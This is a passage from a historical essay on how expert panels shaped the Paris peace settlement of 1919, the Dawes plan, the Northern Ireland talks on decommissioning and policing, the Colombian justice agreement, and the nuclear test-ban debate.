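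The Inquiry's most influential document was a memorandum on war aims that its leaders submitted on 22 December 1917. Wilson and House used a revised version when they drafted the Fourteen Points in the first days of January. Eight of the points concern particular territories, and some of these follow the memorandum closely. Both texts, for example, call for Belgium to be restored without any attempt to limit its sovereignty.

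Wilson also turned some of the memorandum's compromises into principles that later limited what he could concede. The experts had proposed Italian borders that balanced defence against nationality, but Wilson promised to follow "clearly recognizable lines of nationality". For Poland, they had proposed balancing national and economic considerations, but Wilson promised both a state of "indisputably Polish populations" and secure access to the sea. He could not fully keep both promises, because the obvious port was Danzig, which was German (1914-1918-online).

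These revisions help separate the experts' influence from Wilson's own aims. He would probably have given a speech on war aims even without the Inquiry, because the Bolsheviks had published the Allies' secret treaties and he wanted to answer them. The scholars supplied many of the speech's specific terms.

### From advisers to negotiators

In October 1918 Wilson still thought the conference would settle only the main issues, and he wanted the Inquiry's director, Sidney Mezes, to plan accordingly. About twenty of the Inquiry's experts sailed with him to France in December. On the voyage he asked them to tell him what was right and promised to fight for it. The Inquiry ended when the conference opened in January 1919, according to the Center for Research Libraries, and these experts became the American delegation's specialists. They condensed their recommendations on borders into a volume called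 the Black Book.

The conference had far more detail to settle than Wilson had expected. Its main forum at first was the Council of Ten, made up of the heads of government and foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, France and Italy, plus two Japanese representatives. The council created 58 subcommittees and sent many border disputes to commissions, where former Inquiry members represented the United States.

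Many commission members assumed that the Allies would later negotiate with Germany, so they asked for more than they needed. The leaders gradually dropped this plan, and the opening demands often went into the treaty unaltered. The British diplomat Harold Nicolson was certain that the commissions would have left out many of the less reasonable clauses if they had known there would be no negotiation. The experts therefore influenced the treaty, although nobody had intended their proposals to be final.

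The experts had less control over the disputes that went to the Council of Four, where Wilson, David Lloyd George, Georges Clemenceau and the Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, made most of the major decisions from late March. At first, usually only an interpreter joined them. An expert who wanted to influence a decision there had to send a note beforehand or wait for the leaders to call him in.

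### Six decisions compared

| Decision | American experts' advice | Outcome | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border between Denmark and Germany | Let the people of Schleswig vote, zone by zone | Votes in two zones in 1920 fixed the border | No great power had promised the land to anyone |
| Brenner frontier | Stop Italy's border south of the Brenner Pass | Italy received everything up to the pass | Britain and France had promised it in 1915, and Wilson agreed early |
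| Fiume | Give the port to the new Yugoslav state | A free state by treaty in 1920; Italian from 1924 | Wilson took the advice, but Italy would not |
| Danzig | Give the port to Poland | A Free City under the League of Nations, with Polish use of the port | Lloyd George opposed putting so many Germans in Poland |
| Shandong | Return Germany's rights there to China | Japan received them | Japan held the territory and threatened to leave the conference |
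| War pensions | Leave them out of Germany's bill | The leaders included them | Britain wanted them, and Wilson gave way |

Denmark had stayed neutral in the war and did not want a large German minority. A commission that included the American historian Charles Haskins proposed votes in three zones of Schleswig, but the leaders dropped the southernmost zone at the Danish government's request. In 1920 about 75 per cent of voters in the northern zone chose Denmark, and about 80 per cent in the next zone chose Germany. The border still runs between the two zones. The experts worked out the details of a vote that Prussia had promised in 1866 but never held, and no leader had a reason to interfere.

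Hungary's borders show more clearly how much experts could decide when the leaders had little interest. Seymour and his colleagues on the commissions wanted borders somewhat more favorable to Hungary than the French did, and the two sides compromised. The commissions also gave Romania and Czechoslovakia railways that ran through Hungarian-speaking districts. In May 1919 the foreign ministers and then the leaders approved the new borders with little discussion, although the borders left about three million Hungarians in other countries. The victors did not contest the borders among themselves, but Hungary, which had no part in the negotiations, objected strongly.

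Wilson had advice on the Brenner. The Black Book recommended a line about midway between the language border and the frontier that Britain, France and Russia had promised Italy in the secret Treaty of London in 1915. The United States did not officially recognize that treaty, and the American commissioners told the historian William Westermann to say so when he asked how to answer questions about it in the Near East, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Wilson nevertheless accepted the promised frontier, which put some 250,000 German-speakers under Italian rule. His press officer, Ray Stannard Baker, wrote that Wilson had agreed before studying the matter carefully and later regretted it.

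People from the Inquiry had also weakened the case against giving Italy the Brenner, by providing expert support that anyone who wanted to concede it could cite. In October 1918 Lippmann and the journalist Frank Cobb drafted a commentary on the Fourteen Points for House. They acknowledged that a border along the crest of the Alps would violate the principle of nationality, but suggested that Italy might have it for security if the Germans there received autonomy.

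### Fiume and its price

On Fiume, by contrast, Wilson staked his reputation on his experts' advice. Italy already expected to gain Trieste, the former Habsburg Empire's other large Adriatic port. Reill (2020), in *The Fiume Crisis*, explains that Wilson's experts thought gaining Fiume as well would give Italy a monopoly of the region's trade. Italian-speakers were the largest group in the town but made up just under half its people, and South Slavs dominated the surrounding country.

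By April, House and some of his circle, including Mezes, were looking for a compromise. On 17 April six of the specialists, among them Seymour and the geographer Isaiah Bowman, wrote directly to Wilson, urging him not to give way. They warned that war would follow if the Yugoslavs lost Fiume, and that the League of Nations would be fighting on the wrong side. Wilson had lost some of his confidence in House, who had conceded more than Wilson liked while the president was away in Washington. A direct appeal to Wilson was therefore more promising than a year earlier, when House decided what he saw.

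The experts probably strengthened a view Wilson already held. On 23 April he published an appeal to the Italian people to give up Fiume, against the advice of British, French and American advisers, who told him that leaders made such appeals only to the subjects of enemy governments. The Italian delegation walked out. A document in Dodis, the online edition of Switzerland's diplomatic papers, reports the view of Thomas Nelson Page, the American ambassador in Rome, that Wilson had sent experts to Fiume and collected precise information there, but had judged the matter more as a law professor than as a politician.

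Lloyd George and Clemenceau faced a conflict between their 1915 treaty with Italy and Wilson's objections, which a study of railways could not resolve. Minutes of a leaders' meeting that day, published by the Office of the Historian, record that the treaty had allotted Fiume to Croatia, so Italy would break it by keeping the town. But if Italy gave up Fiume and demanded the rest of what the treaty promised, Britain and France would have to support terms that Wilson did not feel able to sign.

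The people of Fiume were another obstacle. Reill gives most weight to the city's own government, which demanded union with Italy for more than two years, whatever the leaders in Paris decided. In September 1919 the Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized the city with a private army. The experts had persuaded the president, or at least kept him from weakening, and he adopted their position as his government's policy. The policy failed at the fourth of the five steps because the other parties would not accept it.

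### Danzig, Shandong and the Covenant

In March 1919 the commission on Poland unanimously recommended giving the Poles Danzig and a wide strip of land connecting it to the rest of the country. Lloyd George objected that the commission's borders would put more than two million Germans in Poland and give Germany a reason for another war. The commission reconsidered and repeated its advice. In early April Wilson sided with Lloyd George, against his own experts. He may have feared that if Poland got a German city because it needed a port, Italy would use the same argument to claim Fiume.

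The leaders then asked Mezes and James Headlam-Morley, a British historian, to help design a Free City under the League and work out how Poland could use the harbour, railways and customs of a city it did not own. Experts had a large part in the final text on Danzig even though the leaders had rejected their colleagues' main recommendation. A researcher who compared the advice only with the clauses on docks and railways would miss that rejection.

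Shandong came up while the Italians were away. Germany had held a leased port, a railway and mines in this Chinese province until Japan occupied them in 1914, and Britain and France had secretly promised Japan their support in 1917. The American specialists on East Asia wanted Germany's rights returned to China, as did three of Wilson's four fellow commissioners, including Lansing. The fourth, House, favoured conceding to Japan. On 30 April Wilson let Japan have the rights in return for an assurance that it would eventually restore Chinese sovereignty.

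Reill attributes this concession to the Italian walkout, and 1914-1918-online agrees that the Italians' absence forced Wilson to give in when Japan also threatened to leave. If so, following the experts on Fiume made it harder for Wilson to follow them on Shandong. But Japan already had possession and the support of two great powers, so it might have won even if Orlando had stayed.

Wilson disliked dissent. Lansing's memoir, *The Peace Negotiations*, prints the letter of February 1920 in which Wilson asked Lansing to resign and wanted a successor whose mind would "more willingly go along with mine". Even so, Wilson kept specialists who disagreed with him on Danzig and Shandong. His choice of advisers therefore does not explain why their advice succeeded on some subjects and failed on others.

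Advisers may also have changed Wilson's mind on a principle he had made famous. He wanted the League's founding document, the Covenant, to include self-determination, the idea that peoples should choose their own government, but the term is missing from the final text. Malcomson (2025) argues in *The Disappearance of Self-Determination from the League of Nations Covenant, January–February 1919* that Wilson's own advisers and members of the British delegation talked him out of it, mostly on 2 and 3 February. The advisers wanted close cooperation with Britain, which had an empire to protect.

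This case does not fit easily with the idea that leaders yield only where they have no strong views. But many recent scholars disagree with Malcomson's reading and doubt that Wilson ever meant self-determination to apply to colonies. The men who persuaded him were also pursuing their own political aim, which had little to do with technical knowledge.

### Pensions and the size of the bill

Before the armistice, the Allies told Germany that it would have to pay for damage to civilians and their property. On a strict reading, this favoured France and Belgium, where the armies had fought. Britain had lost ships but had few ruined towns. British negotiators therefore wanted Germany to pay also for pensions for wounded soldiers and bereaved families, and for the allowances paid to soldiers' families during the war.

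Adding pensions to the claims could help Britain even if Germany paid no more in total. If Germany can pay 40, and France claims 60 for damage and Britain 20, Britain receives a quarter of the money, or 10. If each country then adds 40 for pensions, the claims rise to 100 and 60, and Britain receives 15 of the same 40.

John Foster Dulles, the American delegation's legal adviser on reparations, argued that the agreement with Germany did not cover pensions, and the delegation's other lawyers agreed. Jan Smuts, a South African general and lawyer whom Wilson admired for his work on the League, took the British side. In a memorandum of 31 March, he argued that a discharged soldier was a civilian again, so his pension was compensation for damage to a civilian. Wilson accepted this the next day. Thomas Lamont, a banker advising the delegation, recalled Wilson saying he didn't give a damn for logic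 when the experts objected that his position was illogical.

Smuts had no more technical knowledge than Dulles, and his argument was weaker. He succeeded partly because Wilson trusted him, and partly because Lloyd George needed the money and Wilson needed Lloyd George's support. It is hard to say how much the memorandum itself mattered, since Wilson might have made the same concession without it.

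The American experts lost a second argument, over the total reparations. They wanted the treaty to state a fixed sum that Germany could afford, so that lenders would know what it owed. Lloyd George had won an election in December 1918 amid public expectations of enormous payments, so any realistic figure would have looked like a betrayal. Clemenceau faced similar pressure. The treaty therefore left a Reparation Commission to set the total by May 1921. The American advisers argued for a fixed sum again when Wilson met them on 3 June, but the Allied leaders did not agree to one.

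Lloyd George had received conflicting expert advice on how much Germany could pay. In late 1918 John Maynard Keynes and his Treasury colleagues put the maximum at about £3,000 million and thought £2,000 million more realistic. A committee that included Lord Cunliffe, a former governor of the Bank of England, said £24,000 million. Lloyd George privately doubted the larger figure, but he chose Cunliffe and Lord Sumner, a judge, to represent Britain on reparations in Paris. As the sceptics would predict, he picked experts who would not embarrass him with a low number.

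In April 1919 Keynes, a British negotiator, proposed that Germany issue £1,000 million of bonds, which the Allies and the United States would guarantee. Germany could then buy food and raw materials and begin to pay reparations. Lloyd George supported the plan, but Wilson refused on the advice of his own financial experts, who did not expect Congress to guarantee German debts. Keynes resigned in June and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* that December.

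Keynes portrays the settlement as the work of a few men in a hot room, where the other leaders outwitted Wilson. 1914-1918-online calls this account incomplete and partly untrue, because the foreign ministers settled much of the treaty. His account is fairer to the talks on reparations, in which he took part, than to the work on borders.

### The British and French groups

Wilson's experts met their Allied counterparts often. These counterparts included the British Foreign Office's Political Intelligence Department, which began work in March 1918, and the French government's Comité d'études (study committee) of historians and geographers. *Tying Up the Loose Ends of National Self-Determination* (Prott, 2014) lists eleven meetings between British and American experts from 6 January to 1 March 1919. Prott finds that such contacts shaped the experts' work, but national suspicion and the experts'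 insecure positions kept them from openly debating what self-determination should mean.

The British specialists worked inside a ministry, so experienced diplomats could pass on their advice, and some of the specialists became negotiators. But Lloyd George often relied on his private staff instead of the Foreign Office. The French committee prepared many studies of France's eastern border, where Clemenceau's aims were mostly military. In all three countries, good organization did not guarantee the experts influence over the questions that concerned the head of government most.

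Historians disagree about how much credit the experts deserve. Lawrence Gelfand's *The Inquiry* (1963) is sceptical of the American group's expertise. Erik Goldstein's *Winning the Peace* (1991) takes a more favourable view of the British planners, whose preparation helped Britain most on territorial questions that Lloyd George left to them. Dimitri Kitsikis's *Le rôle des experts* (1972) gives the experts the most credit, and its subtitle describes the conference as the gestation of technocracy in international politics. Prott cautions that Kitsikis leaves out the planning before the conference and uses a fairly narrow range of archives.

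These judgements differ partly because Gelfand concentrates on the quality of reports written before the conference, and Kitsikis on what experts did once it had begun. A poorly informed scholar could still decide where a border ran if he sat on the right commission and no leader objected.

### Why the experts succeeded in 1924

In 1921 the Reparation Commission set Germany's debt at 132 billion gold marks (about £6,600 million), and Germany soon fell behind on its payments. In December 1922 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that financial experts work out what Germany could pay. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, was not interested. Two weeks later French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, to collect reparations by force.

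The occupation badly hurt both sides. German workers refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to support them, which helped to destroy the currency. Gustav Stresemann, who became chancellor in August 1923, called off the resistance in September. France had seized the Ruhr without showing that it could make Germany pay. That autumn Poincaré accepted the kind of inquiry he had rejected a year earlier.

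The Reparation Commission appointed ten experts, two each from the United States, Britain, France, Belgium and Italy. Charles Dawes, a Chicago banker, chaired the committee, and the other American was Owen Young of General Electric. Its official task was only to find ways to balance Germany's budget and stabilize its currency. This allowed the experts to propose affordable payments without recommending a lower total, so no French politician had to announce that he had given up part of the debt.

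The Dawes committee's report of April 1924 proposed that Germany pay 1 billion gold marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth. A foreign loan would supply 800 million of the first billion, and the rest of the money would come from taxes, railways and industry. Germany would pay in marks into an account at its central bank, and a separate committee would convert them into foreign currency only as fast as it could without endangering the exchange rate. This dealt with a danger that Keynes had stressed in 1919. A government can raise marks by taxing its people, but it can obtain enough dollars or francs only if the country exports more than it imports, or borrows the difference abroad.

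The full annual payment under the Dawes plan was worth about £120 million, more than the £100 million or so that Keynes had thought Germany could pay at most. But both figures were far below what many British and French politicians had led voters to expect in 1919.

American money made a large difference in 1924. When the franc fell sharply early that year, France needed a loan from the American bank J.P. Morgan, which made it harder for Poincaré to defy Washington and London. Germany needed American investors too, but the bankers would not sell the German loan while France could declare Germany in default and send in troops on its own. They pressed this point at a conference in London that summer, and the final agreement restricted France's freedom to act alone. No lender could have demanded this in 1919, when Wilson's advisers turned down Keynes's proposed bonds.

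New governments also made agreement easier. Ramsay MacDonald, who led Britain's first Labour government from January 1924, wanted to reconcile France and Germany. Édouard Herriot replaced Poincaré in June, after French voters turned against the parties that supported the occupation. He had less to lose than Poincaré by withdrawing from the Ruhr, and he agreed to do so within a year.

These changes explain why governments wanted a settlement, but not why they adopted this one. The committee mainly contributed a plan that protected the German currency, satisfied lenders and let the French avoid an open retreat. Some of its ideas had circulated for years, and the governments might have found another scheme, but they had failed to agree on one before the committee met.

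The plan still needed the German parliament's approval, because putting the railways under a new company required a two-thirds majority. The Nationalists had denounced the report as a second Versailles, but on 29 August 1924 about half of their deputies voted for the railway law, and it passed.

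## Expert panels in the Northern Ireland and Colombian peace talks

It is hard to tell whether the experts on the Dawes committee of 1924 ended a deadlock or gave governments a respectable way to do what they already wanted. The peace talks in Northern Ireland and Colombia offer better evidence, because governments used several panels for different purposes in each.

### The dispute over weapons in Northern Ireland

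The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, declared a ceasefire in August 1994. The main loyalist groups, which had fought to keep the union with Britain, followed in October. More than a year later all-party talks had still not begun. The British government and the unionist parties wanted the IRA to hand over some weapons first, as proof that it had given up violence. Republicans answered that nobody had asked for this before the ceasefire, and that there would have been no ceasefire if anyone had.

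In November 1995 the British and Irish prime ministers, John Major and John Bruton, asked a three-member body led by George Mitchell to examine the disarmament of armed groups. The other members were Harri Holkeri, a former prime minister of Finland, and John de Chastelain, a Canadian general. They were to consider how the groups could disarm and whether they were committed to doing so, but not the question in dispute, which was whether the groups had to disarm before talks.

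The three members of the International Body on Arms Decommissioning held meetings in Belfast, Dublin and London in December and January, then wrote their report in four days, according to the Quill Project. They addressed when disarmament should happen, even though that question was missing from their remit. They concluded that the armed groups would disarm as part of all-party talks but would not give up any weapons beforehand. Most of the people they had consulted agreed, including many who wanted weapons handed over before talks began. The report suggested that the parties consider some disarmament during the talks, "rather than before or after".

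This left the unionists' fear that armed groups would use the threat of violence to get their way at the table. The body thought that fear was reasonable, and recommended that everyone who took part in the talks commit to six principles:

- to use only democratic and peaceful means;
- to support the total disarmament of all paramilitary groups;
- to let an independent commission verify it;
- to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose its use by others;
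- to abide by any agreement reached, and to use only peaceful methods to change it;
- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, which the groups carried out in their own communities.

The report also recommended how armed groups could disarm. They could destroy their own weapons, provided the commission was satisfied that they had done so. The police would not run forensic tests on the weapons or prosecute people for possessing them, and nothing in the process should look like surrender. In 1997 the British and Irish parliaments passed laws that included the protection from prosecution.

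### Major's reply and the end of the ceasefire

In *John Major's Commons Statement on the Mitchell Report*, Major (1996) accepted the six principles and the technical guidelines but disagreed about the order of events. He pointed out that the body had found the armed groups unwilling to disarm first, not unable to, so he would keep pressing them to start. If they still refused, the alternative was to elect representatives to the talks and deal with weapons in parallel.

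The body had mentioned elections in one paragraph near the end of its report, among matters it called outside its remit. It included the condition that they be broadly acceptable. Major acknowledged that the idea came from Northern Ireland's parties. Unionists liked it, but many nationalists did not. The next day a member of parliament asked whether elections would go ahead only with widespread agreement. Patrick Mayhew, the Northern Ireland Secretary, answered that "there can be no imposition" (Hansard, 1996).

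A commentator in The Independent thought Major had gracefully dropped his old precondition. On this reading, the report gave him a political justification for backing down, which he could not have done alone because his Commons majority had shrunk to a few seats and he sometimes needed unionist votes. To many nationalists, he seemed to have replaced one precondition with another. Both readings are partly right, because after the speech a party could in principle enter talks without any disarmament, which had not been possible before, but it would have to fight an election first.

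On 9 February, sixteen days later, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's docklands that killed two people and injured 40, according to Peace Process History's *Interview with John Major on 24 January 1996* (1996). A bomb of that size takes weeks to prepare, so the IRA had probably begun planning before Major spoke, and perhaps before the body published its report. Major's reply therefore cannot be solely to blame for the end of the ceasefire, but the report did not prevent it.

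On 28 February the two governments announced that all-party talks would begin on 10 June, a date Major confirmed in a statement printed in Hansard (1996). They had aimed to start talks by the end of February, but they set a date only after the bombing, which makes it harder to credit the panel with starting the talks.

### The principles as terms of entry

The talks opened in June 1996 with Mitchell as chairman, and the parties present accepted the six principles. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, had won 15 per cent of the vote in the May elections, but the governments kept it out because there was no ceasefire.

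In May 1997 Tony Blair won a large majority, so the British government no longer needed unionist votes in the Commons. The following month the two governments proposed to deal with the weapons issue during the talks, much as Mitchell's body had suggested. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin accepted the principles in September. The governments also enforced the principles, suspending Sinn Féin for just over two weeks in early 1998 after killings that the police attributed to the IRA. A small loyalist party left in similar circumstances before the governments could expel it.

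The panel's advice was the same in January 1996 and June 1997, but it did not bring Sinn Féin into talks until a prime minister had both the wish and the votes to act on it. The panel therefore could not end the deadlock by itself, but it did give Blair terms he could use without seeming to reward the IRA, because Major had already endorsed them and the unionist parties in the talks had accepted them. Without the panel, Blair would have had to write such terms himself, and unionists would have had more reason to distrust them.

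The armed groups never carried out the body's main suggestion, which was to disarm during the talks. The parties reached the Belfast Agreement in April 1998, before the IRA had given up any weapons. In a December 1999 statement held in CAIN (1999), an archive at Ulster University, the independent disarmament commission, which de Chastelain now led, was still waiting for the groups to begin and repeated that nobody could impose disarmament on them. The IRA destroyed its first weapons in 2001. The proposal still helped because both sides could join the talks without having conceded anything on weapons, although a count of adopted recommendations would record it as a failure.

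### Why the negotiators left policing to a commission

The 1998 negotiators could not agree on policing. About 8 per cent of Royal Ulster Constabulary officers were Catholic, compared with more than 40 per cent of the population. Republicans wanted to disband the force, while unionists honoured it for the roughly 300 officers who had died in the conflict. The agreement set up a commission to propose a "new beginning" for policing (Oversight Commissioner, 2004). Its chairman was Chris Patten, a former Conservative minister and the last British governor of Hong Kong.

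The Patten Commission contributed to the settlement before it had met. Unionists could support the agreement believing that the commission would reform the police force gently, while nationalists could support it believing that the commission would replace the force. Voters approved the agreement in May 1998 without knowing which it would do, and Patten did not report until September 1999. The panel was used for delay, as sceptics describe, but the delay was valuable because a fight over the police in April 1998 might well have prevented any agreement.

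The commission made 175 recommendations. The Oversight Commissioner (2000) reports that it tested its proposals by asking, among other things, whether they would make the police more representative and free of partisan control. The commission proposed a new name and badge, equal recruitment of Catholics and non-Catholics, and a Policing Board to hold the chief constable to account. It also recommended an overseer from outside Northern Ireland to check that the government carried out the plan faithfully.

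*Commentary on the NIO Implementation Plan relating to the Patten Commission report* (2001), by the Belfast human rights group CAJ, records that many people thought the government's first policing bill was far from what Patten had envisaged. Parliament then changed the bill substantially. The first version gives a rough idea of what ministers would have done without outside pressure, so the amendments are some evidence of the commission's influence. But nationalist politicians and the Irish government were also pressing for changes, and Patten's text gave them specific changes to demand.

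By May 2007 the government and the police had fully carried out 140 of the 175 recommendations (80 per cent). The Oversight Commissioner's *Report 19* (2007) praises the new board and the human rights training, but finds that the police had made little progress in replacing fortified stations. The share of Catholic officers had risen to about 21 per cent. But *issues of the past have established a barrier in the road* (2007), a post on the political blog Slugger O'Toole, points out that there were fewer Catholics in the senior ranks than in 1999. Sinn Féin took its seats on the Policing Board only in May 2007, nearly eight years after Patten reported.

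### Punishment and the Colombian deadlock

In Colombia the hardest question was what to do with people who had committed atrocities. The government of Juan Manuel Santos had been negotiating in Havana since 2012 with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that had fought the state for five decades in a conflict that had killed more than 200,000 people. The FARC's leaders would not sign an agreement that sent them to prison, but Colombia belonged to the International Criminal Court, which can take up a case if a country is unwilling to prosecute it genuinely. IFIT's *Los debates de La Habana* (2021), an insiders' account, lists other disputes over this question, such as whether former guerrillas could hold political office while serving their sentences.

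Norway had already quietly convened seven legal experts in early 2014, after consulting both sides. Two of them advised the FARC. Segura and Mechoulan (2017), in *Made in Havana*, report that this "New York group" met thirteen times over two years and never tried to reach a common position. Its members wrote short papers as individuals, some of which the two delegations saw. Segura and Mechoulan credit the group with the idea of a special tribunal and with helping to persuade the FARC that the demand for justice was more than a government whim, and that the process could fail without a credible legal response to serious crimes.

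The talks came close to collapse in the spring of 2015. The FARC killed 11 soldiers at an army camp, the government killed more than 20 guerrillas in return, and the FARC called off its unilateral ceasefire. In May Santos phoned Douglass Cassel, an American human rights lawyer, and in July the two sides set up a group of six jurists, three from each.

Santos's other choices were Manuel José Cepeda and Juan Carlos Henao, both former presidents of Colombia's constitutional court. The FARC chose Enrique Santiago, a Spanish communist whom the Colombian press called "the FARC's attorney"; Diego Martínez, a human rights lawyer; and Álvaro Leyva, a former minister who had mediated in earlier talks. Cassel had successfully sued the Colombian state over an air force bombing that killed 17 villagers, according to Colombia Reports' *Six soldiers killed in southern Colombia guerrilla attack*. His record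 probably made him more credible to the FARC than an ordinary government lawyer would have been.

### What the six jurists agreed

The jurists met for about 25 days between July and September, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Wager*, which relies on Cassel's account. The FARC wanted its members to make amends to victims without losing their liberty. The jurists designed a tribunal whose sentences would depend on whether people told the truth. A person who admitted serious crimes and cooperated would spend five to eight years working on reparations, confined but not in prison. Someone who denied them and lost the case could go to prison for up to 20 years.

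This gave a guilty commander a strong reason to confess. It also let the FARC tell its fighters that nobody who confessed would go to prison, and let the government tell foreign courts that there was no amnesty for war crimes. The tribunal would also judge soldiers for crimes connected with the war. Human Rights Watch (2015) cites the defence minister's statement that these would include the army's systematic killing of as many as 3,000 civilians between 2002 and 2008.

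Pope Francis was due in Havana on 20 September, and the FARC hoped to show him an agreement. The jurists worked through the night in their last session but missed the visit by a few days. Santos and the FARC's leader, Timoleón Jiménez, announced the deal on 23 September, and the two sides signed the full justice text in December. Santos said a final peace accord would follow within six months, according to WOLA (2015), a Washington research group. It took eleven months because the negotiators still had to agree on how the FARC would disarm.

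Segura and Mechoulan, who interviewed participants, call the jurists "extremely effective" in breaking the impasse. They also report friction between the jurists and the government's negotiators, some of whom doubted that voters would accept an agreement without prison sentences.

### The referendum of 2016

Those doubts proved justified on 2 October 2016, when voters rejected the peace accord by 50.2 per cent to 49.8 on a turnout of about 37 per cent. Many observers blamed the absence of prison sentences. The jurists' solution must have cost votes, but the result does not prove that it caused the defeat, because almost any unpopular clause could have decided such a close vote.

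The government collected 455 proposed changes from the accord's opponents and took them to Havana. The revised accord changed several parts of the justice chapter.

| Issue | First accord | Accord of November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Some foreign judges | Colombian judges only |
| Confinement | Vague about where and how strictly | Judges set the place and hours, in an area no larger than one of the FARC's disarmament zones |
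| Life of the tribunal | No fixed end | Ten years to bring charges and five more to finish cases, with extensions possible |
| FARC property | General promise to pay reparations | The FARC must list its assets and use them for reparations |
| Prison for those who confess promptly | None | None |

Foreign jurists kept a smaller role as advisers to the court, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Foreign Jurists in the Colombian Special Jurisdiction for Peace* (2017) discusses. The central bargain in the jurists' plan survived, but the party of the former president Álvaro Uribe attacked the new version too, which Sur's *Nuevo acuerdo en La Habana* criticises. Santos sent the accord to Congress rather than risk a second referendum, and Congress approved it with no votes against after the opponents had walked out. The advice had failed at ratification, the last of the five steps, and the government got it through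 by having Congress ratify the accord instead of voters.

### Santos's advisers and the historians

Santos also had a group of foreign advisers who worked only for him. They included Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff during the Northern Ireland talks; Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli foreign minister; William Ury, a Harvard negotiation specialist; and Joaquín Villalobos, a former guerrilla commander from El Salvador. Página 3's *International mediators in Colombia* (2016) reports that they met Santos and his team about 30 times during four years of talks. LADB (2015) reports that they held a closed meeting with the government's negotiators in January 2015.

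President Santos's advisers had far better access to him than the jurists had to both leaders together, but the advisers' influence is harder to establish because they advised on how to negotiate and left no text to compare with the accord. In *Building a new Colombia*, Powell (2021) says that he passed on lessons from Northern Ireland, and gives Santos most of the credit. The short six-point agenda might reflect such advice, but Segura and Mechoulan, who consider it perhaps the most important achievement of the secret talks, trace it to the government's own study of why earlier talks with the FARC had failed.

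In 2014 the negotiators asked a historical commission of 12 experts and two rapporteurs to explain the origins of the war, why it had lasted and how it had affected people (Red de Estudios En memoria, 2015, *Conversatorio a propósito del Informe de la Comisión Histórica del Conflicto*). Each side chose half the members, who wrote separate essays. *Los nombres de nuestra guerra* (Benavides, 2018) describes a public dispute between Renán Vega, whom the FARC had chosen, and Eduardo Pizarro, the government's choice as rapporteur.

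The essays reached no common conclusion, but they did not need to, because they were meant to inform the negotiators and prepare for a later truth commission. A single official history might even have done harm, since the two sides could end the war without agreeing on who had started it.

### Conditions the successful panels shared

Mitchell's body and the six jurists each worked on a narrow subject that was holding up the rest of the talks. The historians had the same two sponsors as the jurists and the same balance of appointments, but their subject was the whole war, and they probably could not have produced a clause that both sides would sign. Mitchell's case suggests that a panel should have a narrow subject but be free to go beyond its remit to address the question in dispute. If his body had kept strictly to its remit, it would have described how to destroy weapons without addressing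 when to do so.

The parties also trusted members of each panel, though for different reasons. Mitchell and his colleagues were outsiders with no stake in Northern Ireland. Most of the Colombian jurists were partisans, and each side trusted its own three. Partisan members help when a panel has to bargain. Santiago, for example, could tell the FARC's leaders that a clause was the best they would get, and they had reason to believe him. But partisan members also make a panel somewhat less like an advisory body and more like a second negotiating team.

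Delay was already doing the parties serious harm. The FARC had shrunk from about 20,000 fighters in 2002 to about 7,000, but the army could not defeat it, and the Colombian public was losing patience after three years of talks. In Northern Ireland, the ceasefires had still not brought republicans into negotiations by January 1996, and the governments risked a return to war. The harm from delay may matter more than the other two conditions. A narrow question put to trusted people was not enough in early 1996, when Major and the IRA both behaved as if they could wait.

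A sceptic would say that the parties compromised only because delay was hurting them. In Northern Ireland, meeting halfway between "before" and "after" was the most obvious compromise. In Colombia, parts of the solution also already existed. The tribunal came from the New York group, and the eight-year limit matched the maximum in an earlier deal with right-wing paramilitaries. Many participants thought that meetings with 60 victims of the war in 2014 had already changed the FARC's attitude to its crimes. Ramírez-Gutiérrez and Quiroga-Villamarín point out in *Shredded* that legal expertise was available to everyone, including the accord's opponents. The presence of jurists therefore does not explain why one view of justice prevailed.

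This explains where the ideas came from better than it explains the timing. The tribunal had been under discussion since 2014, and the victims had gone home by December of that year, but the talks were still close to collapse in May 2015. The six jurists then produced an agreement in seven weeks. The panels also did not simply write what their sponsors wanted. Mitchell's panel told Major that his demand would not be met, and the jurists' plan worried the government's negotiators.

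The sceptic can fairly reply to the last point that Santos may have wanted a deal without prison more than his negotiators did, and appointed jurists who could reach one without them. In that case he used the jurists partly to bypass his own delegation, which is a form of legitimation, though he still needed them to find terms that the FARC would accept. The jurists probably brought the justice agreement forward by months and settled much of its detail. If the talks would otherwise have collapsed in 2015, as Cassel feared, their contribution was much larger, but both sides had resumed talks after earlier crises without a panel.

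## Whether agreements built on technical advice last

Experts' influence over the text of an agreement may matter little if the agreement then fails at home. Colombian voters rejected the settlement that the six jurists had helped to write, and the government rescued it by turning to Congress. Two nuclear agreements were not rescued in this way. Scientists helped to settle the terms of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but the US Senate rejected it. Nuclear experts negotiated for both sides when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but Donald Trump later took the United States out of that agreement.

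### The price of the laboratories' consent

In October 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months and required them to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. Between the suspension and that deadline, it allowed up to 15 tests to address specific safety or reliability problems. In spring 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Bill Clinton's new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15, three of them for Britain.

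O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons, and she called a meeting of laboratory directors and outside experts before deciding. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the outsiders, describes it in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert from the Livermore laboratory, doubted the technical case for the tests. The only new safety feature proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had already refused. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised governments on nuclear weapons for decades, wanted the tests to go ahead because he thought the Senate would not approve a test ban without the laboratory directors' support.

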